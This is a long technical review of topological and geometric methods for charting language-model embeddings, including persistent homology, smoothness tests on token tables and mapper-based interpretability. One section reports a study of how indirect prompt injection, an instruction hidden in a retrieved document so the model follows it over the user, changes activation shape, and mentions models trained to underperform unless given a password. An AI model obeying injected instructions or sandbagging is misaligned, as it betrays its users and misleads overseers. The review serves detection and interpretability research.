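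*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) also reports limited loops and cavities throughout a transformer's training. The embedding clusters merge at smaller distances as training proceeds. The paper describes this as growing connectivity, but the whole cloud may have shrunk instead.

### Loops that last from layer to layer

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, found far more loops by building the cloud differently. Each point represents a whole prompt by its last token's vector. In every layer, they join each prompt to its four nearest neighbours and fill in the triangles. They follow loops from one layer to the next by finding the edges and triangles that consecutive layers share. In this method, called zigzag persistence, a loop's birth and death are layers instead of distances.

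The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, with 16 subsets of 500 prompts from each dataset. Early layers produced many short-lived loops, which suggests that the prompts' relative positions were changing quickly. Loops that first appeared in the middle layers were the most likely to persist. Smaller adjustments followed, and the last two or three layers rearranged the prompts again.

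Gardinazzi and colleagues report tens of thousands of loops per layer, but we can learn little from the count because most of them could come from the way the prompts are linked. Linking each of 8,000 prompts to four neighbours gives up to 32,000 edges. Connecting all the prompts without a loop takes only 7,999, so there can be about 24,000 loops before any triangles are filled in. Gardinazzi and colleagues also chose four neighbours because that setting gave the most holes.

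How long loops last is more informative. The researchers tested their account of the phases by removing five consecutive layers at a time. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, removing early layers brought accuracy close to chance. Removing layers after the middle did much less harm, except for the last few.

They then used the lifetimes to choose which layers to prune, and compared the results with two methods that measure how similar the vectors in different layers are. Across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the zigzag method gave higher accuracy in five, the same in three and lower in three. Lifetimes seem to track how much each layer rearranges the prompts, but simpler measures do this about as well. *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that process images and text, using tokens rather than prompts as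 the points.

### Prompts with hidden instructions

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attack changes the shape of the cloud. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model retrieves, so that the model will follow it instead of the user's request. Fay and colleagues took last-token activations for clean prompts and prompts poisoned in this way, in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer they analysed, they drew 64 subsamples of clean activations and 64 of poisoned ones, with 4,096 activations in each subsample. They then computed the barcode of each subsample and summarized it in 41 numbers.

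Poisoned prompts typically had fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer. Their clusters also merged at larger distances. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", a confusing name because the poisoned points are farther apart. They report the same pattern in two models they had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

Much of this could be a difference in scale. Multiplying every activation by 1.1 raises all births, deaths and lifetimes by 10 per cent without changing the shape or the number of loops. But the difference in the number of loops was the least consistent part of the pattern. Its direction varied between layers in Llama 3 70B and reversed at layer 32 in Phi-3-mini. Fay and colleagues also found that lifetimes were more uniform for clean prompts, which scaling alone wouldn't explain.

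A classifier using the barcode summaries separated clean from poisoned subsamples perfectly in every layer tested. The best linear classifier reached 99.5 per cent on Mistral's first layer, but it classified single activations, while each barcode describes 4,096 of them. Classifying groups is much easier, just as it is easier to tell whether a group is made up of men or women from 4,096 heights than to tell one person's sex from their height. The training and test subsamples must also share many prompts, because drawing 64 sets of 4,096 takes 262,144 activations per class and the whole dataset has only a little over 62,000 examples.

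Fay and colleagues say they are mainly interested in explaining the difference rather than in detection, and their second analysis does more to explain it. For each prompt, they plot a separate cloud with one point per coordinate of the activation, positioned by that coordinate's values in two consecutive layers. In Mistral, the total loop lifetime started higher for clean prompts and fell in deeper layers, while for poisoned prompts it started lower and rose. The two diverged around layer 12. The team standardized the values, which rules out a simple difference in scale. The difference disappeared when they randomly permuted the coordinates, so it depends on how coordinates are paired between layers.

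Neither analysis isolates the effect of the attack itself. A poisoned prompt contains an extra task, often taken from a safety benchmark, so its content differs from a clean prompt's. Inserting harmless instructions of similar length into clean prompts would show how much of the effect comes from the added text.

### Loops during fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used the same 41 numbers to follow four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters during fine-tuning. They trained each model on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both, and recorded its activations for the same 750 prompts at each checkpoint. Unlike Fay and colleagues, they did not treat overlapping subsamples as independent observations in their statistical tests.

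The barcodes changed most near the start of training. In Gemma 3 1B, the change in loops between checkpoints peaked around step 20. To test whether this early concentration was chance, Malhotra and colleagues shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recalculated how much of the total change fell in the first third of training. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the real order gave a higher share than expected from shuffling. The test rules out a random order of changes, but not an ordinary cause such as larger weight updates early in training.

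Simple measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre and the average distance between points, also showed the early burst, but they soon returned to their baseline while the loops kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues take this as evidence of continuing reorganization, but small shifts in many short-lived loops could have the same effect. Repeating the measurement with only the longest bars would help to check this. In the three models without earlier instruction training, the barcodes changed while refusals of harmful prompts stayed at about 2 to 3 per cent.

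### Loops in random data

Random points form loops too. In *Maximally Persistent Cycles in Random Geometric Complexes*, Bobrowski, Kahle and Skraba (2015) proved that for points scattered uniformly at random in a cube, the largest ratio of death to birth among the loops grows slowly, in proportion to $\log n/\log\log n$, where $n$ is the average number of points. This expression is 3.6 for a thousand points and 5.3 for a million, though the actual ratio differs by a constant factor.

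*On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) points out that to judge a loop, we need to know what barcodes look like when there is only noise. Experiments summarized in *Cluster-Persistence for Weighted Graphs* (2023) suggest that the distribution of death-to-birth ratios depends on the dimension but not on how the random points were generated. If this holds for embeddings, researchers would have a standard test for individual loops. None of the language-model studies above relies on such a test.

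A comparison with shuffled data can mislead if the shuffling destroys too much. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) examines scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity instead of text, and calls the model's loops robust because 11 of 12 layers had significantly more loop structure than shuffled copies. Kendiukhov (2026) tested 183 hypotheses about the same model's geometry in *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* and reports that some initially positive findings did not survive stricter controls.

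Shuffling the coordinates breaks every correlation between them, so the shuffled cloud can differ from the original in much more than its loops. Kendiukhov found that shuffling raised the effective number of dimensions in the last layer of scGPT from 1.6 to 28.9.

Noise in high dimensions can obscure a real loop. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) shows that with enough noisy coordinates, all distances become nearly equal. Suppose we put the twelve-point circle in 768 dimensions and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate. The noise adds about 15.4 to each squared distance, so the loop lasts roughly from 3.95 to 4.28 instead of from 0.52 to 1.73, and the ratio of death to birth falls from 3.3 to about 1.1. Random variation of about 0.1 in each distance makes the loop still harder to detect.

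In the tests in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023), standard persistent homology struggled with high-dimensional noise, but two distances based on a nearest-neighbour graph still worked well. One of them, diffusion distance, compares where random walks from two points tend to go. The choice of distance matters for language models because Fay and colleagues and Malhotra and colleagues both used Euclidean distance, which a few large coordinates can dominate.

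Computing time limits how far researchers can check these choices. A sample of 4,096 points has about 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion possible triangles, and doubling the sample quadruples the pairs. This is one reason Fay and colleagues used subsamples and computed only clusters and loops.

### What a hole consists of

A barcode gives the birth and death of a loop but not the sentences around it. Software can return one set of points that encircles the hole, but the set usually isn't unique. On the twelve-point circle, at a threshold of 1.1, a path through all twelve points and a path through every other point go around the same hole. If the points were sentences, someone who read only the six on the shorter path might interpret the hole differently from someone who read all twelve.

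A barcode does not show why the middle of a loop is empty. The model may never produce activations there, or the researchers may not have chosen prompts that would produce them. Fay and colleagues say they do not try to interpret the content of their loops.

It is harder still to show that a model uses a hole. The model processes prompts one at a time, so when each point is a separate prompt, no single computation contains the hole. With the weekday circle, researchers could move one activation to another day and predict the new answer, but they can't derive such a prediction from a barcode. In *Hidden Holes*, all the tokens around a hole belong to one sentence, so a model could in principle use their arrangement. Fitz and colleagues measured these holes but did not intervene on them.

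## Testing whether token embeddings lie on a smooth surface

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) introduces a statistical test of the common assumption that token embeddings lie on or near a smooth surface, and applies it to the input tables of four language models. These tables are fixed, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of prompts or layers. The paper concludes that the tokens don't lie on a smooth surface, and that prompts containing irregular tokens will probably get less stable answers. The first conclusion rests on fewer tokens than the paper's counts suggest, and the second doesn't follow from the first.

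### Counting neighbours

If points are spread evenly over a flat surface, the number within a distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^2$, because the area does. In $d$ dimensions it grows as $r^d$. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line whose slope is the dimension:

$$\log N(r) \approx d \log r + \text{constant}$$

Suppose that 10 tokens lie within radius 1 of some token and 80 lie within radius 2. The count grows by a factor of 8 when the radius doubles, so the slope is $\log 8/\log 2 = 3$. If 320 tokens lie within radius 4, the count only quadruples when the radius doubles again, and the slope drops to 2. If 2,560 tokens lie within radius 4 instead, the count grows by a factor of 32 and the slope rises to 5.

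On a manifold without edges, the slope stays the same for small radii, so a statistically significant rise or drop is evidence against one. But the slope can also drop on a smooth surface with edges, such as a long ribbon 1 cm wide. A small disc around a point in the middle fits inside the ribbon, so the area it covers grows as $r^2$. A disc much wider than the ribbon covers only a strip of it, whose area grows in proportion to $r$, so the slope falls from 2 to 1.

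The ribbon is a simple case of what Robinson and colleagues call a fibre bundle. A fibre bundle has a long-range shape, the base, and a short-range shape, the fibre, which is the same at every point of the base. The ribbon's length is the base and its width is the fibre. In data, the base might be a signal and the fibre the noise around it. Robinson and colleagues prove that in a fibre bundle the slope can only fall as the radius grows, from the dimension of the whole space to that of the base. The drop from 3 to 2 is therefore evidence against a manifold but not against a fibre bundle, while the rise from 3 to 5 is evidence against both. Their fibre bundles are smooth manifolds that may have edges, so a token that fails only the manifold test could still lie on a smooth surface.

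These rules hold only for radii below the shape's reach, which is the largest distance r such that every point less than r from the shape has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Tight bends lower the reach, and so do parts that come close to each other. A wire bent into a hairpin with two long parallel strands 0.1 apart has a reach of at most 0.05. If the wire has 100 points per unit of length, a point in the middle of one strand has about 20 neighbours within 0.1 and about 75 within 0.2, because the larger circle also includes part of the other strand. The slope rises from 1 to 1.9. Anyone who assumed a reach of 0.2 or more would reject both hypotheses, although the wire is smooth.

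Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan published a test for manifolds with a given reach in 2016, but Robinson and colleagues found it unusable because it omits the values of key constants. In their own test, they set the reach by inspecting the curves of a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that the true reach may be smaller. A rejection at a point therefore means that the tokens near it either don't lie on a smooth surface or lie on one that bends sharply.

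The test computes the distance between every pair of tokens, draws the curve for each token and checks for changes of slope at a smaller and a larger radius. It rejects a hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.001. Three GPT-2 tokens illustrate the idea, though none has a p-value below that threshold. The curve for "#" is straight, with a slope of about 53. The curve for "¢" becomes flatter at a radius of about 3.9. The curve for "\$" changes slope at 3.8 and becomes steeper at 4.0.

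### The four models

The preprint of the paper reports these results, with the median local dimension followed by the lower and upper quartiles:

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle, smaller / larger radius | Dimension, smaller radius | Dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 (20–531) | 14 (8–32) |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 (4,096–4,096) | 11 (8–14) |
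| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 (9–220) | 6 (5–9) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 (2–235) | 5 (2–145) |

The preprint's text describes fibre-bundle rejections as more frequent at the larger radius, but its tables list 13 at the smaller radius and 10 at the larger. The GPT-2 list contains "laughable" and "Thankfully" twice, so 68 may be the number of slope changes rather than tokens.

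Local dimension varies with the kind of token. On their conference poster, Robinson and colleagues label three peaks in the distribution for GPT-2. One consists of numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions, another of single English words, and the third mostly of word fragments. In *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024), Robinson, Dey and Sweet had already estimated a median dimension of 15.8 for GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit and 498 for the rest. They concluded that the token set is a stratified manifold, made of smooth pieces of different dimensions that fit together, like the disc and stick of a lollipop.

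Varying dimension is not enough to show irregularity. A cluster of numbers on a 16-dimensional surface and a separate cluster of words on a 498-dimensional one would not form a single manifold, but each could be smooth everywhere. Finding where smoothness fails requires looking at individual tokens, as the 2025 test does. Robinson and colleagues also caution in the later paper that rejecting a smooth shape doesn't show what shape the tokens have instead.

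There is particular reason for caution about the very high dimensions. For Llemma, all three quartiles at the smaller radius equal the number of coordinates, so the estimate has probably hit a ceiling. At a slope of 389, a radius 1 per cent larger contains 48 times as many tokens. If that slope held throughout, a 2 per cent increase in radius would raise the count from ten tokens to GPT-2's whole vocabulary. A slope this steep may mean only that a token is almost equally far from many others. The 2024 paper also notes that the right range of radii for the estimate "depends delicately" on the individual curve.

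### How many rejections chance would produce

The reported rejections number 68 for GPT-2, 54 for Pythia, 33 for Llemma and 40 for Mistral, which is between 0.10 and 0.14 per cent of each vocabulary. A test with a threshold of 0.001 rejects a true hypothesis in 0.1 per cent of cases, so about 50 rejections each for GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each for Llemma and Mistral would be expected even if every token lay on a smooth surface.

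According to the preprint, the smallest p-values in its table are corrected for multiple testing. If the correction covers the whole vocabulary, chance should produce almost no rejections, and every reported one would deserve attention. But then it would be a strange coincidence that four different models all have rejection rates so close to one in a thousand. It seems more likely that the correction doesn't cover the number of tokens, in which case most of the listed tokens could be false alarms.

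Seven tokens still count as irregular under a stricter threshold of 5 per cent divided by the number of tokens in the vocabulary: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral and "psychotic" in Pythia. One irregular token is enough to show that a table doesn't lie entirely on a smooth surface of the assumed reach, so the paper's main claim could still hold for all four models. Only "Xan" would remain as evidence against fibre bundles. In Llemma, the test rejects a fibre bundle at only one token, with a p-value of about 0.0003, and about ten of the 32,016 tokens would get a value that low by chance.

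Uneven density can also mimic a change of dimension. The 2024 paper explicitly assumes that tokens are spread roughly uniformly over their surface. Suppose instead that they lie on a straight line and are three times as dense beyond a distance of 1 from some token as within it. If that token has 10 neighbours within 0.5, it has 20 within 1 and 80 within 2. The slope rises from 1 to 2, even though a line has only one dimension. Words do form dense clusters, so a token just outside one could fail the test for this reason. Scattering artificial tokens unevenly over a known smooth surface and counting the rejections would be a useful check.

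### Words with several meanings

Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregularities come from words with more than one meaning. They build on Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), who linked singularities in word embeddings to polysemy. A singularity is a point where a space fails to be a manifold, such as the place where the lollipop's stick meets its disc. The link to polysemy is plausible because a word with two unrelated meanings has only one vector in the table. If that vector has to lie close to two otherwise separate groups of words, the groups may touch there.

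In the lists, "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb. "Wins" can also begin "winsome", and "aunder" is part of "launder", which applies to both clothes and money. But many common words have several uses, and the lists also include "laughable" and "Thankfully", which have few. Linking irregularity to multiple meanings would require showing that irregular tokens have more meanings than other tokens of similar frequency.

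The comparison between Llemma and Mistral counts against the homonym explanation. The two models share a vocabulary, so we might expect a homonym that causes an irregularity in one to cause one in the other. Apart from Cyrillic tokens, which the lists don't identify, no token appears on both models' lists. Robinson and colleagues interpret such differences as a fingerprint of each model's training, but false alarms would also produce this lack of overlap.

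Other patterns in the lists are also less clear than described. Robinson and colleagues describe GPT-2's irregular tokens as ones that can only begin a word, but the tables mark only 45 of the 68 that way. They describe Pythia's as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings, but the list includes "Hebrew", "reasonable", "chairman" and "Austria". The natural baseline for judging any of these patterns would be the share of such tokens in the whole vocabulary.

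The poster illustrates polysemy with "ly" in Mistral, which appears as a pinch point between adverb-forming suffixes and other word parts. A pinch point is where a shape narrows to a single point, as between two links in a chain of sausages. The picture shows only three principal components, so the pinch may come from the projection. The preprint's list of rejections doesn't include "ly", though it does include "ember", which looks like a sharp tip in the same picture.

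### What context can and cannot repair

Robinson and colleagues give two mathematical arguments against relying on the surrounding words to resolve ambiguity. The first starts from a lemma about the product of two spaces, which consists of all pairs with one point from each space. According to the lemma, if the product and one of the spaces are both manifolds, then so is the other space.

A sequence of $w$ tokens is a pair consisting of its first $w - 1$ tokens and its last token. If the set of single tokens isn't a manifold, then sequences of length $w - 1$ and sequences of length $w$ can't both form manifolds. At best, sequences of alternate lengths are free of singularities, so a longer context doesn't remove them permanently.

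The lemma holds for smooth surfaces in Euclidean space, which is the case that matters here, but not for topological spaces in general. The dogbone space, which R. H. Bing constructed in the 1950s, isn't a manifold, even though its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The larger limitation is that "context" in the argument means a sequence of fixed vectors side by side, before attention has mixed them. The lemma therefore has no bearing on whether the contextual embeddings of "monitor" in two different sentences end up far apart.

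The second argument concerns the output. Let $d$ be the dimension of a smooth manifold that contains all the tokens, $\ell$ the number of coordinates per token, $w$ the length of the context window and $m$ the number of output tokens that someone records. The theorem has two conditions:

$$m > \frac{2wd}{\ell} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w \ge m$$

If both conditions hold, a generic transformer maps the set of token sequences into the output without tearing it or merging any points, so the singularities remain. For Mistral, $w$ and $\ell$ are both 4,096. With the median dimension of 48, $m$ must exceed 96, so 97 output tokens are enough. Pythia needs 217. GPT-2 would need 1,038, slightly more than its window of 1,024, and Llemma would need 8,193, well over its window of 4,096. With the dimensions from the larger radius, all four models meet the conditions with at most 38 tokens.

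These calculations are optimistic, because a manifold that contains all the tokens needs at least the dimension of the highest-dimensional part of the token set, and half of the tokens have a local dimension above the median. "Generic" is also weaker than it sounds, since it means roughly that an arbitrarily small change would turn any exception into a typical case. Trained transformers aren't chosen at random, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular trained model is typical. The poster extends the conclusion to fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can change the input table and therefore the token set.

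### From irregular tokens to unstable answers

In their abstract for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Robinson and colleagues predict that if two prompts have the same meaning and one contains an irregular token, the answer to that prompt "will likely exhibit less stability". The poster says only that instabilities may result.

A model can preserve a singularity without amplifying small changes. For example, the point where the two lines of an X cross is a singularity. Shrinking the X to a hundredth of its size preserves the crossing but makes every distance a hundred times smaller. How strongly an output responds to a small change depends on the model's Jacobian, which Benfenati and colleagues used to compute their pullback metric. The neighbour counts contain no information about the Jacobian, so a smooth model can respond more weakly at an irregular token than at a regular one.

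The prediction therefore needs its own experiment, which the preprint leaves to future work. One could compare pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, with an irregular token in one and a regular token of the same meaning in the other. The two tokens should be about equally frequent and equally far from their neighbours, since rare or distant tokens might cause unstable answers for other reasons. Sampling many answers to each prompt, and to lightly reworded versions of it, would show whether irregular tokens affect the stability of the answers. The poster also suggests a link to glitch tokens, which trigger strange behaviour in a model. Comparing the lists of irregular tokens with known glitch tokens would be an easy first check.

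Researchers from the same group have linked performance to local dimension, though not to irregular tokens. In *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*, Dey, Robinson and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 and Llemma more than 160,000 mathematical questions, and Llemma answered five times as many correctly. They attribute the difference partly to the geometry of the number tokens. GPT-2's 1,694 number tokens lie close together on a surface of roughly constant dimension, so the researchers expect GPT-2 to treat numbers as interchangeable. Llemma has only 44 number tokens, and they are spread out.

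But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the token set, because it covers only two models and they differ in many other ways. Llemma has about 7 billion parameters to GPT-2's 125 million, and its developers optimized it for mathematics. Llemma also represents most numbers with a few short tokens, while GPT-2 has a single token for a number like 354, and this difference could affect arithmetic regardless of the geometry.

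### Recovering the token set from a model's answers

The theorem about output builds on Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*. This paper asks whether someone without access to the input table could reconstruct its shape from the model's answers. The method gives each token a new set of coordinates:

1. Clear the context, so that earlier questions have no influence.
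2. Send a prompt that consists of a fixed beginning followed by the token.
3. Record an answer of $m$ tokens.
4. Repeat this many times to estimate the probabilities of the $\ell$ most likely tokens at each position.
5. Use the resulting $m \times \ell$ probabilities as the token's coordinates.

In this paper, $\ell$ is the number of probabilities per position rather than the number of coordinates in the table. As long as $\ell$ is the smaller of these two numbers, the main condition is $m\ell > 2d$. A bent loop of wire illustrates the factor of 2. The loop has one dimension, and its shadow on a wall, which gives two measurements per point, may cross itself. Three measurements per point are usually enough to distinguish all its points. The theorem applies to generic models and generic choices of measurement, and it also requires the answer to be no longer than the context window.

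The reconstruction preserves the token set only up to stretching and bending, so distances can change. Robinson and colleagues list persistent homology among the preserved features, but this is true of the number of holes and not of the births and deaths in a barcode, which are distances. For example, stretching a circle into a long thin ellipse leaves one loop but changes its lifetime in the barcode.

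They tested the method on Llemma. They estimated that the tokens' local dimension was at most 14 and allowed 28 dimensions for the manifold containing them all, so they needed more than 56 coordinates. They recorded the three highest probabilities at each of 30 positions, for a total of 90 coordinates. Collecting the responses for all 32,016 tokens took 13 hours on a laptop.

The local dimensions estimated from the answers were mostly close to 10, like the larger-radius estimates from the actual table. The researchers also compared this version with two others that recorded far more probabilities, using 200 tokens, half sampled at random and half with a known dimension below 5. All three versions distinguished the two groups, although the estimates were noisy and biased towards the middle. This separation is better evidence than the agreement near 10, which noise and bias alone might produce.

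The 90-number version doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because it ignores which tokens the probabilities belong to. If a model gives "cat" 70 per cent and "dog" 30 per cent in one case and the reverse in another, the 90 numbers are the same. Sorting the probabilities also creates kinks where two of them change places, but the theorem requires smooth measurements. Robinson and colleagues checked only the dimension and leave the rest of the shape to future work.

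In the actual embedding table, most of Llemma's tokens have two distinct dimensions, a high one at small radii and a low one at larger radii. The change of slope that separates them wasn't clearly visible in the model's answers, so this irregularity may not persist into the output. For the token "}", the curve from the table rises almost vertically at a radius of about 1.2. Robinson and colleagues think the high-dimensional part mostly reflects noise and has less effect on the answers. The radius is consistent with noise, since independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.013 in each of 4,096 coordinates would put two otherwise identical tokens about 1.2 apart.

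This shows that a feature can be prominent in the input table but hard to find in the model's behaviour. It doesn't refute the theorem, because Llemma doesn't meet the theorem's conditions when the small-radius dimension is used, and sampling error may have blurred the curves.

### The token set and the space around it

A vocabulary is a finite set of points, and a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it twists enough. The test is therefore whether a surface without sharp bends describes the tokens well. A negative result applies only to the tokens. The space that contains them consists of all vectors with 768 or 4,096 coordinates, and it is flat and smooth regardless of where the tokens lie.

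Robinson and colleagues agree that the full space is a manifold but argue that a transformer acts only on the tokens. That is true of ordinary input to the first layer, apart from the position vectors that some models add. But the model's function is also defined between the tokens, and methods that follow null directions, such as SiMEC, rely on that function being smooth, not on the token set being smooth.

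Problems arise when a method has to convert vectors back into tokens, as SiMEC does. If tokens are dense in one region and sparse in another, the same step can end next to a near-synonym or far from any token. According to the 2024 paper, nearly half of the number tokens in Llemma and Mistral are isolated from all others. For such a token, a nearest-neighbour swap like those of Conti and colleagues would be a large change, even if the researcher intended a small one.

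Irregularity is a more direct problem for methods that estimate the shape of the token set from the tokens themselves. A single dimension estimate for a whole vocabulary means little if the local dimension ranges from 5 to 500. Distances measured along the supposed surface can change abruptly near a singularity and are infinite between disconnected pieces. UMAP assumes a manifold and draws a smooth layout even when the data don't come from one. Carrière and colleagues' guarantees for mapper graphs wouldn't apply near an irregular token.

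None of these results covers the activations in later layers, where researchers found the circle of weekdays and the curve of character counts. The test works on any cloud of points, so it could be applied there. But activations, unlike a fixed vocabulary, depend on which texts the researcher chooses. Texts with many sentences about Monday and few about Tuesday would produce a cloud that is dense in one place and sparse in another, which is enough to change the slopes.

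## What the checks in these cases can and cannot confirm

The smoothness test produces a p-value, Explainable Mapper produces a similarity score, and the steering experiments produce a changed answer. These results confirm different things, and each can miss a different mistake, though any of them can look like confirmation that a chart is right.

| Case | What researchers chart | What they change | What they count as confirmation | Error that could pass unnoticed |
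|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoBERT | Contextual embeddings, as a mapper graph | The weights, by fine-tuning | Nodes become purer as accuracy rises | A theme that fits only the nodes someone opened |
| Explainable Mapper | The same kind of graph | The words around the focus word | Original and edited sentences get similar descriptions | A description that fits the neighbouring clusters too |
| Token swaps | Distances in the input table | One token | Three norms give similar rankings | Vector length mistaken for meaning |
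| Training on one example (same case) | Which sentences share a learned change | The weights | More transfer within a known class than between classes | Shared wording mistaken for a shared concept |
| Null directions | Input vectors with the same output | Input vectors | The output stays constant | A search that never gets far from the original text |
| Curves of activations | Average activations for days or character counts | Activations | The output changes to match | A pathway that the model doesn't normally use |
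| Persistent homology | Clusters and loops in a cloud of points | Prompts or training | Barcodes differ between conditions | A difference in scale or content mistaken for one in shape |
| Smoothness test | The input table | Nothing | A p-value below 0.001 | Uneven density mistaken for a singularity |

### Four questions about a chart

Someone who explains a region of a chart usually claims that the structure is in the data, that the explanation doesn't depend on trivial details, that it names what the embeddings encode, and that the model uses that property. Each of these claims can be false while the others are true.

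Robinson and colleagues designed their test to determine whether structure is in the data or was produced by the method, though density can make its results misleading. Mapper graphs change with the number of intervals and the clustering distance, and the homology studies lack a standard comparison with random clouds, so neither is enough on its own to answer this question. The evidence is better for the weekday clusters, which Gupta and colleagues still found in ordinary web text. Null directions can be explained by counting, because any classifier with few labels must have hundreds of them.

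Only Explainable Mapper measures whether its verbal explanations are stable. In the other cases, people wrote the explanations, and no one checked whether a second person would write the same ones.

**Does the explanation describe what the embeddings encode?** Gupta and colleagues made the clearest attempt to answer this. They tested whether the weekday circle also represents the time of day and found that it doesn't. Rozner and Shain also tested against known classes, such as the two uses of "-er". The purity rule in TopoBERT predicts which answers the model gets wrong, but it doesn't test any description of a node.

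**Does the model use the structure?** The work on character counts gives the best evidence that it does, because the proposed mechanism predicted a mistake that the model then made on unedited activations. Steering along the weekday curve is weaker evidence, given the objection that an edit can work through an otherwise unused pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that objection in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showing that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov et al.'s definition. SiMEC gives a negative answer, since it finds changes that don't affect a classifier's output. The mapper graphs, the barcodes and the smoothness test don't address whether a model uses the structure.

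### Patterns that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied what single coordinates of BERT's last layer encode. They represented each of 624,712 sentences from four datasets by the vector of its start marker, then read the sentences with the highest values on a given coordinate.

For the same coordinate, 221, in the same model, the top sentences differed across three datasets. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a Wikipedia dataset reported events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The Quora sentences alone had seemed to show clearly what the coordinate represented.

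To find out how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values on one coordinate, others contained those with the highest values along a random direction, and the rest were random selections. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for coordinates, 27 of 33 for random directions and 4 of 29 for random selections. Across the four datasets, a coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

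The most worrying result is that random directions, which nobody expects to mean anything to BERT, had top sentences with a theme as often as real coordinates did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to sentences at the far end of a direction often being close to each other in the full space, where close sentences tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbouring sentences differ between datasets. A linear classifier could tell the four datasets apart with high accuracy. Whether a theme is found also depends partly on the annotator, since one found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

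Some patterns held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into fifths by their value on a coordinate and checked whether a given token's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. In any one dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of coordinate-token pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. For about 1.6 per cent of pairs, the frequency changed steadily in the same direction in all four datasets. Given the single-dataset rates, about 0.06 per cent would be expected if the datasets had nothing in common. So BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning, but reading the top ten sentences from one dataset is a poor way to find them.

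A mapper node is a neighbourhood by construction, so a shared theme is even less surprising there. The theme may be true of the sentences in the node, but the corpus determines which sentences are in it. Yan and colleagues used one corpus for their fine-tuned models and another for the models without fine-tuning, so they never charted the same model on two corpora. They already have a rule for placing a new sentence on the graph, which they use for trajectories. Applying that rule to sentences from news articles or novels would show whether those that land in a Factbook node still fit the node's explanation.

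### The same problem in newer models

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured a related effect in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Two of them also worked on Explainable Mapper. They studied features from sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries that Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circle. A feature is active on some text and inactive on the rest, much as a sentence is inside a cluster or outside it, so the lessons largely carry over.

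One language model explained each feature and another tried to predict from the explanation where the feature would be active. In a test called simulation, the scoring model predicts the activity at every token. In detection, it only says which passages activate the feature. The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

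$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}}$$

An intraclass correlation (ICC) close to 1 means that a feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. At 0, the scores don't measure any lasting property of the features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

| What changed | Simulation, Pythia / Apertus | Detection, Pythia / Apertus |
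|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changed the scores, but drawing different examples from the same corpus changed them greatly. This exposes a weakness of the consistency score, which never involves a new draw. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the explanations using cosine similarity and BERTScore, the two kinds of measure that Explainable Mapper offers. The explanations stayed similar even when their predictive scores varied substantially.

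Some of the dependence on the corpus could be legitimate, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the problem persisted between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text. Average scores did not reveal it, because the mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora even though the ranking of individual features changed.

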